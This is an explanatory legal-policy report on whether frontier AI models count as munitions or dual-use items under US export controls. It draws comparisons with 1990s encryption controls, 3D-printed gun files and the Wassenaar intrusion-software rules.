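# Munitions, dual-use technology or neither: export control of AI models and how builders can prepare for losing access

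## What the law means by a munition, a dual-use item and an export

Export control laws require government permission before certain goods, software or information go to foreign countries or foreign persons. They usually apply to items such as missiles, machine tools and computer chips. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to two commercial AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That raised the question of whether a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) counts as a weapon, a civilian good that also has military uses, or neither.

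If a frontier model were a munition, its developer would have to register with the State Department and, with a few exemptions, get approval before giving the model to any foreign person, whether abroad or in the United States. If it were a dual-use item, the developer could export it to some countries without a license but would need one for others. If it were neither, the developer could provide it to most customers without permission, though the government would still have some power to stop particular sales.

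### Two sets of rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover munitions, called "defense articles" in the regulations. The Arms Export Control Act gives the President power over trade in them, and the President has delegated control of exports to the Secretary of State. Under *22 CFR Part 120*, the State Department decides what goes on the US Munitions List, with the Defense Department's concurrence.

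The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items, meaning items with civilian and military uses, and most other things that leave the country. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly every item in the United States, and every item of US origin anywhere, is "subject to the EAR" unless another agency has exclusive control of it or an exclusion applies. But an item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. BIS keeps a narrower Commerce Control List of items that concern it, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

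| | Munitions (ITAR) | Dual-use and other items (EAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | State Department, Directorate of Defense Trade Controls | Commerce Department, BIS |
| Statute | Arms Export Control Act | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Holding place for new items | Category XXI of the Munitions List | The temporary "0Y521" series of ECCNs |
| Registration | Every US manufacturer or exporter of defense articles, including a manufacturer that never exports | No general registration |
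| License | Needed for every export unless an exemption applies | Depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use |
| Exceptions | Exemptions, open only to registered firms and mostly closed for embargoed countries | License exceptions, many of them tied to particular ECCNs |
| Foreign staff | Sharing data counts as an export to every country where the person holds or ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency | Sharing data counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency |
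| Item built into another product | Generally stays under control | A foreign product with a small share of controlled US content (10 or 25 percent by value, depending on destination) often falls outside |
| Penalties | Criminal prosecution; debarment from the defense trade | Criminal prosecution; orders denying export privileges |

Section 120.3 of the ITAR, *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services* (eCFR), sets the legal test for a munition. An article qualifies if it meets the criteria of an existing entry on the Munitions List or performs as well as something already listed. For a new kind of article, the State Department must find that it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" great enough to justify control. In making that finding, officials consider what the article does, how well it does it, and how other nations control similar articles.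 An article that meets this test goes in Category XXI until the department writes its own entry for it.

Under a note to the same section, the intended use after export, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor. For an AI model, the decision would depend on what the model can do. A developer could not keep a model off the list merely by showing that its customers use it to draft contracts and fix software, and an army's purchase of an ordinary chatbot would not make the chatbot a munition.

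Two other features of the ITAR would affect anyone who sells or builds on a model of this class. First, the ITAR controls "defense services", which include helping a foreign person use a defense article, in the United States or abroad. Training a foreign customer's staff can therefore need approval even if no equipment changes hands. The EAR has a narrower counterpart, which covers help that US persons give to weapons of mass destruction programs and to certain military-intelligence users. Second, according to eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, the State Department may suspend or revoke any license without prior notice when it judges that this serves national security or foreign policy "or is otherwise advisable". The same rules exclude such decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency in court.

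### The order of classification, and the case of thermal cameras

Exporters must check the control lists in the order set by the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*, starting with the Munitions List. If an entry there describes the item, the item is a defense article and the search ends. Otherwise the exporter turns to the Commerce Control List and first checks the "600 series", which covers military items that the State Department used to control, along with similar entries for spacecraft. The ordinary dual-use entries come next. An item that no entry describes is classified as EAR99. Most everyday goods are in this class and can usually be exported without a license, though an EAR99 item may still need one for a prohibited user, use or destination.

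The first two characters of an ECCN show the item's category and type. In 6A003, the entry for cameras, the 6 stands for sensors and lasers and the A for equipment. A D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology, roughly the know-how for developing, making or using an item.

When a company cannot tell which list applies, it can ask the State Department for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. The State Department consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and must give a preliminary response within 10 working days. If 45 days pass without a final answer, the company may ask for faster handling.

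Thermal cameras on the munitions and dual-use lists use much the same technology, so a camera's specifications decide which list it falls under. A Department of Energy presentation gives three examples of dual-use cameras under entry 6A003: a $1,499 handheld monocular that can detect an animal's heat at up to 3,740 feet, a $5,400 security camera for guarding a perimeter, and a $6,000 camera core that delivers 30 frames a second at 640 by 512 pixels. A camera that delivers nine frames a second or fewer can fall under a less strict entry, 6A993, because it is too slow to be of much use for following a moving target.

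The Munitions List, as printed in the eCFR, covers mobile reconnaissance and surveillance systems that recognize a target in real time from more than three kilometers away. The entry defines the target as a standard NATO tank, 2.3 meters wide and 6.4 meters long. The list also covers infrared systems on a stabilized mount above a stated size and steadiness. Entries like these apply whether the buyer is military or civilian.

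Other entries depend on the camera's history. Some cover a system only if it is "specially designed for a military end user". A system falls outside that phrase if its maker developed it knowing that both military and civilian customers would use it, but a maker that classifies its own product must prove this with documents from the time of development. Two cameras with similar sensors can therefore be on different lists because one began as an army project. A general-purpose AI model would probably fall outside an entry worded this way, since its developer intends it for civilian customers from the start, but that would not exempt it from an entry that set a performance level.

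The lines between these categories also move. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *2012 Night Vision Assessment* (2012) surveyed an industry whose products were on both the munitions and dual-use lists. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) rewrote the munitions category for imaging equipment and removed certain items from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components* (2024) then eased a special license requirement for shipping dual-use cameras to some of the closest US allies. Regulators could make these changes because engineers can measure a frame rate or a recognition range. Whoever writes an entry for AI models has to find a property that is as easy to measure.

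Other countries draw a similar line between arms and dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 has 42 participating states, including the United States, most of Europe, India and Russia. They maintain common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each state enforces through its own law. The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 sets one control list and one set of licensing rules for all member states, while arms exports remain largely a national matter.

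### What counts as an export

In law, an export includes sending controlled information out of the country as well as shipping goods. If an engineer at an American camera company emails controlled production drawings to a supplier in Germany, she has exported them. Carrying the drawings there on a laptop would also be an export.

On Tuesday she opens the same drawings on her screen for a colleague in the next office, who is in the United States on a work visa. She has made a "deemed export". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, the section of the EAR that defines the term, treats giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A "release" triggers the rule, and it happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the controlled information, or receives the information in speech or writing.

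Under these rules, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a person with protected status such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments and companies organized abroad. If the colleague had a green card, Tuesday's conversation would need no license. Suppose instead that he grew up in Iran as an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian citizen. If the drawings show a dual-use camera, the engineer has exported them to Canada. If the camera is on the Munitions List, she has also exported them to Iran, because every citizenship a person has ever held counts under the ITAR. This difference would immediately affect a company with an international research staff, such as a leading AI developer.

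The two regimes also treat software differently. The EAR rule on deemed exports covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. The ITAR definition of technical data includes software directly related to a defense article and makes no exception for object code.

On Friday the engineer wants to post the drawings on a public website. Under the EAR, technology and software that someone has made available to the public without restrictions, including by posting on the open internet, is "published" and no longer subject to the regulations. BIS makes exceptions for certain encryption software and for files used to make guns. The ITAR have a similar category, the "public domain", which covers material in bookstores, libraries and patents. Internet posting is not on the ITAR list, and the nearest item, unlimited public release in any form, requires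 prior approval from the responsible government agency. So the engineer could probably remove the dual-use camera's drawings from EAR control by publishing them, if the company let her, but publishing the military camera's drawings could be a violation. This may be the largest practical difference between the two regimes for developers who give their models away.

BIS can also require a license for an item without listing it, whatever its ECCN, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a confidential written notice to one company that it now needs a license for a stated kind of transaction. One of the provisions behind the June 2026 letter covers any item subject to the EAR where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to certain foreign military-intelligence users, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends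 Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. An unlisted product can therefore become restricted in a day, and its customers may learn of it only when the product stops working.

### Weights, access and the legal terms

These definitions were developed for drawings and machines, whereas a user can receive either an AI model itself or only access to it. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training, and its architecture, the design that determines how those numbers combine. Someone who holds both can run, alter and copy the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Most commercial frontier models are available only by API access, which means that the model stays on the provider's servers and the customer sends requests and receives answers over the internet. The provider can refuse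 a request, block a user or switch the model off. It can also add safeguards against dangerous requests, which some users try to defeat with a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that makes the safeguards fail.

The existing terms fit weights fairly well. Sending them to a data center in Frankfurt is a transmission out of the country, like the engineer's email. Giving a foreign employee in California access to them is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Posting them for anyone to download resembles publication. API access is harder to classify because the customer gets the model's answers but not the model itself, and lawyers disagree about whether that is a release.

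## Encryption in the 1990s: from munition to dual-use item

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed most exports of strong encryption under the same rules as missiles. By 2000 companies could sell it in most countries after a single technical review, and anyone could post encryption source code online. The controls held back commercial encryption for years, though critics of export controls on AI cite this history as proof that governments cannot control software.

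### Why encryption was on the Munitions List

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of cryptographic equipment were governments and armies, so the State Department put all of it on the Munitions List. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) recounts how the market changed in the 1970s. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, an IBM-developed cipher with a 56-bit key, for its sensitive but unclassified information. Academics were also inventing public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key.

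The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on publishing such research but got only a voluntary arrangement in which authors could send it their papers for an opinion. No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States, but companies needed permission to sell it abroad. Diffie and Landau argue that the government used this requirement to hold back encryption at home as well.

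As a munition, an encryption product needed a license that named the product and the actual customer, but software makers often sold through resellers and did not know who that customer was. Approval could take weeks or months, longer than many businesses take to buy even a major system. The Commerce Department's rules were easier for exporters. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study of cryptography policy, Commerce had 120 days to decide on an application and had to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign competition.

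The State Department made some exceptions. Banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, and products that only checked a user's identity moved to the Commerce Department's control. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on easier treatment for mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. To qualify, a program had to use one of two approved ciphers, and users had to be unable to alter it. If it used a public-key method to exchange the secret key, that method's keys were limited to 512 bits. The vendor proved compliance by encrypting test data from the State Department and sending back the result.

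Key length is as easy to measure as a thermal camera's frame rate, but unlike frame rate, it does not separate civilian from military products. A low frame rate is enough for a homeowner's camera, but as Diffie and Landau point out, a bank that moves a billion dollars needs a cipher as strong as one for top-secret messages.

### What a 40-bit key was worth

A key is a string of zeros and ones, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try them one after another.

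- A 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion.
- A 128-bit key has 2^128 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^38.
- The second number is 2^88 times the first, or about 3 × 10^26 times as large.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered an American edition with 128-bit keys and an export edition with 40-bit keys. The early export edition also created a 128-bit key, but it sent 88 of those bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the remaining 40.

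In August 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found the key to a recorded 40-bit Netscape session in eight days. He used about 120 workstations and a few larger parallel computers. Trying all 2^40 keys in eight days requires testing about 1.6 million keys a second. At that speed, trying every 128-bit key would take about 7 × 10^24 years.

The 40-bit key limit was too low to protect a company's product plans or personnel files even when the government agreed to it in 1992. At the time, according to Diffie and Landau, one personal computer could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month.

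### Zimmermann's program and Karn's disk

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year whether this was illegal export. The government dropped the case in January 1996 and gave no reason.

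Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the book. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book is why the investigation ended, since prosecutors would have had to argue that an American publisher could not sell a book abroad. Prosecutors never confirmed this.

Philip Karn, an engineer, tested whether the State Department treated printed code differently from code on a disk. In February 1994 he asked whether he needed a license to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers. Within three weeks the department answered that its export controls did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a defense article and rejected two appeals.

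Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the classification. On the constitutional claim, he assumed that source code was speech but applied a fairly lenient test, because the government was restricting the disk for its usefulness to foreigners in encrypting messages, not for any idea in the code. The restriction passed that test. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and declined to second-guess that policy. He also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn had conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

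The appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the rules.

### The move to the Commerce Department

On November 15, 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. In a memorandum, the White House (1996) explained that people outside the military increasingly used encryption to protect their data and that the market mattered to the US economy. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, put the transfer into effect on December 30 with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

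Exporters gained little at first. Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), kept several features of munitions control. Commerce did not have to consider whether foreign companies sold comparable products. The Justice Department got a vote on license decisions. Commerce had to control training for foreigners as strictly as the munitions rules did. The order also required controls on encryption software because of its "functional capacity", regardless of any information the code might convey. Under the new rules, the usual exemption for published software did not cover encryption, and posting a program on the web counted as an export unless the author blocked foreign access. The conditions attached to an item can therefore matter more than which official list it is on.

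In return for easier licensing, the government also wanted "key recovery", under which a third party would keep a spare key that the police could obtain. The government had already promoted a cipher with built-in access for its own agencies in 1993, but hardly anyone had adopted it. *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service report last updated in January 2001, describes how the government retreated from this demand and from the limits on key length.

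| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | 56-bit products may go abroad if the maker promises a key-recovery system within two years; products that already have key recovery may use keys of any length |
| May 1997 | Products designed for financial transactions may use keys of any length after one review |
| 1998 | 56-bit products no longer need the promise; stronger products may go to subsidiaries of US companies, insurers and medical users |
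| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length may go to non-government users after a technical review, except in seven countries that the US lists as supporters of terrorism; retail products may also go to governments |
| October 2000 | Government buyers in 23 countries, including the EU's members, get the same treatment as private ones |

The January 2000 rule also let authors publish encryption source code on the internet without a license if they notified the government. BIS later removed published encryption source code from the EAR, and since 2021 authors have had to notify BIS and the NSA only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Encryption products remain on the Commerce Control List (software under entry 5D002), but most qualify for a license exception or a less strict entry.

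### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

While the government was easing these rules, two professors argued in court that they violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. Export regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, a common tool that turns any input into a short output that nobody can reverse. Bernstein wanted to make a point about these regulations, and Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him he needed a license to export the code, his English instructions and his academic paper, though it later cleared the paper. He sued in 1995.

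A federal district judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. Judge Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. A license requirement was therefore a "prior restraint", a demand for official permission before someone speaks. Courts allow prior restraints only with strict safeguards, which she found missing. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once they referred an application to the President, and an applicant who was refused could not challenge the decision in court.

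The government replied that it cared only about what the code did in a computer. Fletcher answered that speech does not lose its protection because it has a useful function, and noted that computers would soon obey spoken commands too. In dissent, Judge Nelson wrote that most people who receive encryption code want to encrypt messages and have no interest in reading the code. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own work.

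Less than five months later, in September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the ruling because the court's judges had voted to rehear the case with a larger panel. Before the rehearing, the January 2000 rule changed the regulations, and the court returned the case to the district judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein then challenged the new rules, but the judge dismissed that challenge in 2003 without deciding whether they were constitutional. According to Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, a government lawyer had promised that researchers collaborating at conferences would not have to report every change to an algorithm. The judge wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

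Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but told him that an electronic copy would need a license if it contained controlled software. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, added that national security could still justify restrictions if the government showed that the harm was real and that the rules would reduce it. The court sent the case back to the trial court to consider the amended regulations.

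Junger's case therefore set a precedent that source code is speech, but neither case left an appeals court ruling that export controls on encryption were unconstitutional. Fletcher's opinion also expressly declined to address object code, which, like a model's weights, people cannot readily read. The lawsuits may still have hastened the government's retreat, since it changed its rules twice while Bernstein's case was under way. But companies were pressing for the same changes, and committees in both houses of Congress had approved bills to loosen the controls.

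### What the controls delayed and what they damaged

President Clinton's 1996 order said that encryption exports could harm national security even where foreigners could buy comparable products, and the government kept significant limits for another three years. That position is nearly the opposite of the usual lesson, found in Michael Aaron Cody's Foreign Policy In Focus essay *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), that the Clinton administration moved encryption to the Commerce Department once it was clear that nobody could contain published mathematics.

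Officials feared that encryption would hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug traffickers from American intelligence. The National Research Council concluded that the controls were mainly meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government learn about new products and influence them. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to more and more communications in the long run.

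The controls probably delayed the spread of encryption. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, call it "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption both abroad and at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it had to build products it could export. Selling a stronger edition at home cost more and made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption, or none, to everyone. In 2000 only a tiny share of the world's communications was encrypted, though Diffie and Landau also blame the cost and difficulty of adding encryption to existing systems. Nobody has separated the effect of the controls from these other causes.

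The delay was valuable to the NSA because its equipment had only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If few people used encryption, their messages stood out and the agency could keep them for later, but if everyone used it, even with weak keys, there would be too many to store. For years the controls helped to keep encryption out of the software that most people used, although a determined foreigner could still get PGP.

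The export policy was meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but it still left Americans exposed 15 years after the government gave it up, because many web servers continued to support the weak ciphers so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, an attack that let someone intercepting a connection trick many browsers and servers into using a 512-bit key, the maximum in the 1992 export terms. By then anyone could break such a key in hours with about $100 of rented computing power. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's own public website. Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, which exploited 512-bit keys in a different method of key exchange and affected about 8 percent of the million most popular websites. In 2016 DROWN, an attack that used export ciphers in an obsolete protocol, threatened about a third of all servers offering secure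 web connections.

### How a hosted model differs

Encryption programs were easy to copy. PGP's source code fit in a book, and an ordinary personal computer could run the program. Once a copy had left the country, the government could not get it back.

A customer with API access to an AI model has no copy to pass on. Cody argues that controls on AI must fail because a model is a file that anyone can send in seconds, which is a good argument about open-weight models and stolen weights. But customers of Claude Fable 5 did not have the file, so they lost access when its developer switched the model off in June 2026.

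His other argument applies better to hosted models. He notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had broadly similar hacking abilities, stayed available during the shutdown. Karn made a similar objection when he told the court that foreigners could already get his code. But GPT-5.5 also ran on an American company's servers, so the government could have restricted it too. The government could not restrict encryption software on foreign websites, and it cannot restrict open-weight models that people abroad have already downloaded.

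The free-speech cases would also help a model provider less than they helped Bernstein and Junger. Both men wanted to publish code for others to read, whereas a provider that closes a foreign customer's account is withholding a service. The provider could still argue that the model's answers are speech, but neither court had to consider that question.

Export controls on a hosted model can still affect Americans, as the encryption controls did. In the 1990s, companies sold weakened products in the United States too, because producing a second edition cost too much. In 2026, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

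## Gun files and hacking tools: two later controls on software and data

In the 2010s the US government also applied export controls to files for 3D-printing guns and to tools for breaking into computers. It treated the gun files as munitions data at first, and copies were all over the internet by the time it transferred control of them to the Commerce Department. It always classed the hacking tools as dual-use items, but its first draft rule also covered much of routine computer security work, and it took six years to write a workable replacement.

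### A pistol that anyone could download

In late 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas organization that promotes access to guns, began posting gun files online. The best known were for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Others were for the lower receiver of an AR-15 rifle, the part that all the other parts attach to. Federal law treats only this part as a firearm, and it normally carries the serial number, so someone who makes one at home can build a rifle that the police cannot trace.

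On May 8, 2013, the State Department wrote to Defense Distributed that it might have released munitions data without approval. The department required it to take the files down and ask for a ruling on whether the Munitions List covered them. Defense Distributed complied because deliberate violations can bring fines of more than a million dollars and up to 20 years in prison. By then, people had downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times, according to Judge Jones's dissent in the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016).

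The department reasoned that foreigners can open a public web page, so posting munitions data there exports it to them. It held that the ITAR's public-domain exemption did not apply, because the exemption covered only information that was already public. Jones wrote that in nearly 40 years of munitions controls the department had never before enforced them against files on the internet.

Defense Distributed waited two years for its ruling, although a preliminary response was due within 10 working days. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the department decided that six of the original files were munitions data.

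In 2015 Defense Distributed and a gun rights group sued, arguing among other things that the department was censoring speech. They asked for an order letting them post files during the case. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one. The majority weighed the harm of each possible mistake without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that wrongly refusing the order would violate the plaintiffs' rights for a limited time, while wrongly granting it would mean that new files stayed on foreign websites "essentially forever", even if the government later won.

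Defense Distributed replied that this had already happened to its first files, which anyone could get from The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. The majority answered that the organization planned to post many more, including files for cutting metal rifle receivers on a desktop milling machine it sold. Jones objected that similar weapons information was all over the internet, and that even a short ban on publishing does irreparable harm.

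The majority's reasoning is a good argument for controlling a file or an open-weight model before anyone releases it, but gives little reason to control one that thousands of people already have.

### The settlement and the move to Commerce

The government settled on June 29, 2018. According to a 2023 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, the State Department temporarily took the files off the Munitions List on July 27 and approved them for public release. Several states sued, and within days a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change nationwide.

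In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments moved most non-automatic guns and the related files to the Commerce Control List. The State Department had concluded that these guns gave no critical military or intelligence advantage and had no inherently military function. Many commenters objected that soldiers and police use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) that military use is not decisive, since a sidearm also has many uses outside the army. Fully automatic weapons, silencers and magazines of 50 rounds or more stayed on the Munitions List.

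The move would have freed the gun files, because the EAR normally stop applying to software once someone posts it for the public. BIS's 2018 draft accepted that result. After many of the nearly 3,000 comments on the draft objected, BIS wrote a special rule, now paragraph (c) of eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. A file posted online stays under control if it meets two conditions:

- It is for producing a complete firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver.
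- It is in a format that a 3D printer or computer-controlled milling machine can use directly.

The Commerce rule is much narrower than the munitions rules, which also cover blueprints, photographs and written instructions. It lets Americans print gun designs in books, discuss them online, and hand or mail the machine-ready files to one another. BIS conceded that printed guns have little military value and justified the rule by citing the danger of arms trafficking and terrorism. It answered free-speech objections by arguing that the files are functional, since they make a machine produce a gun.

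The change of list made little difference, however, to the files at the center of the dispute. Posting them still counts as a release to every country and needs a license from BIS, with no license exception, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). The states' lawsuit kept the files under the State Department until May 26, 2021, when an appeals court ruling let the transfer take full effect (Federal Register, 2021).

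### Where people could get the files

| Period | What Defense Distributed offered |
|---|---|
| Late 2012 to May 2013 | Free downloads for anyone in the world |
| May 2013 to July 2018 | None of the files that the State Department classed as munitions data |
| Late July 2018 | Free downloads again, for a few days |
| August to November 2018 | USB drives and memory cards by mail |
| Since 2020 | Encrypted online transfers to screened customers in the United States |

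Copies stayed on other websites throughout. Even after the Commerce rule took effect, the files seemed as common as ever on file-sharing sites, according to 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security Imposes EAR Restrictions*. So the munitions label controlled one publisher, whose name and address the government knew, but had no visible effect on the copies. It had more effect on unreleased files, since Defense Distributed put no new gun files online without approval between the 2013 letter and the 2016 ruling.

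Its current system resembles API access more than open publication, because it checks each customer before sending anything. It refuses people outside the United States. It also refuses people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms license, because the state made sending them such files a crime in November 2018.

Defense Distributed challenged the New Jersey law and lost in February 2026. The Third Circuit held in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses, or means to use, for expression. Defense Distributed had not described its files in enough detail for the court to tell whether they were that kind of code. The organization has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and in September 2026 the justices directed New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond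 in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

If the ruling stands, it could weaken a free-speech defense of open-weight models. Junger won protection for source code, which programmers read, but a developer would have to show that publishing a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, is also a form of expression.

### The definition of intrusion software

In December 2013 the states of the Wassenaar Arrangement added hacking tools to their common list of dual-use goods. France and Britain had proposed the controls out of concern for human rights, according to joint comments by civil society groups that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, published (EFF (2015)). The states defined "intrusion software" by two tests, and a program must meet both:

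1. Its makers specially designed or modified it to escape detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections.
2. It extracts or changes data, or it alters the normal running of a program so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

The controls applied to the systems that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. A company therefore needs a license to sell a spyware control system abroad, but a traveler whose phone carries spyware does not need one to cross a border.

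The definition describes what a program does, and attackers and defenders often need programs that do the same thing. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, or vulnerability, in other software. Criminals write exploits to break in, and security researchers write them to prove that a flaw is real. Companies also pay penetration testers to attack the companies' networks and find weak points before criminals do.

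In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its version of the controls, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which proposed a license requirement for every country except Canada. The requirement covered penetration testing products that use intrusion software, and unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Officials would normally refuse a license for any item that included or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. They could also demand parts of the source code. BIS acknowledged that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses and asked them for that information.

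### Reporting a flaw to a foreign company

Suppose an American researcher finds a flaw in a router made by a company in Taiwan. To convince the company that the flaw is real, she writes a short program that exploits it, then emails the company the program and an explanation of how it works.

BIS tried to reassure researchers like her by publishing answers to common questions. It said in one answer that she could send the program to the manufacturer without a license, but in another that information on preparing an exploit for delivery was controlled. EFF (2015) did not see how she could send a working program without including such information.

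She could have avoided the problem by posting everything on a public website, since published information is outside the EAR. But then criminals would have had the exploit before the company could fix the router. The draft therefore made reporting a flaw privately, the safer method, legally riskier than publishing it.

Large companies faced the same question internally. Google's Martin and Willis (2015) warned that July that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because its engineers work in many countries and the rule could have covered their emails, bug trackers and even some conversations. Google had also paid outside researchers from over 30 countries more than $4 million for finding flaws. It asked BIS for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer.

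Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), written after BIS had clarified the draft, disagreed with this reading and argued that the draft did not restrict research on exploits or even their sale. EFF (2015) blamed the American wording more than the international agreement, pointing out that Britain's version did not cover the reporting of flaws. BIS later largely agreed with the critics, writing in the Federal Register (2021) that almost 300 comments had revealed serious problems with the draft's scope. Many commenters had also criticized the underlying Wassenaar entries as too broad and technically inaccurate, so a new American draft would not have been enough.

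### Exceptions for purpose and user

The United States abandoned the draft and renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar states in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the states agreed to reword the hardware and software entries around "command and control", to aim them more precisely at tools for malicious use. They also agreed to exempt products that only deliver basic software updates, and technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" (getting a flaw fixed) or "cyber incident response" (dealing with an attack).

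BIS added the new version to US law in an October 2021 rule, which took effect on March 7, 2022, after a delay (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022). The rule still requires licenses for intrusion tools and certain systems that monitor internet traffic, but a license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) removes the requirement for most destinations.

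| Who receives the tool | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| A company, person or government agency in most countries | Yes |
| A private user in a country that raises national security concerns or is under a US arms embargo, such as China | Only for reporting flaws or responding to attacks; intrusion tools may also go to subsidiaries of US companies, financial firms, insurers and medical institutions |
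| A government user in one of the countries that BIS restricts | No, with narrow exceptions for dealing with attacks in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Anyone in a country under the strictest controls, such as Iran or Cuba | No |

ACE also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission.

Under these rules the researcher can email her explanation to Taiwan, or to a manufacturer in China, without a license. A penetration testing company can sell its product to a German bank without a license, but it needs one if it has reason to think a buyer will use the product to break into other people's computers. BIS relied on who the user is, what the user wants to do and whether the target's owner has agreed, because it found no technical property that separates attack from defense.

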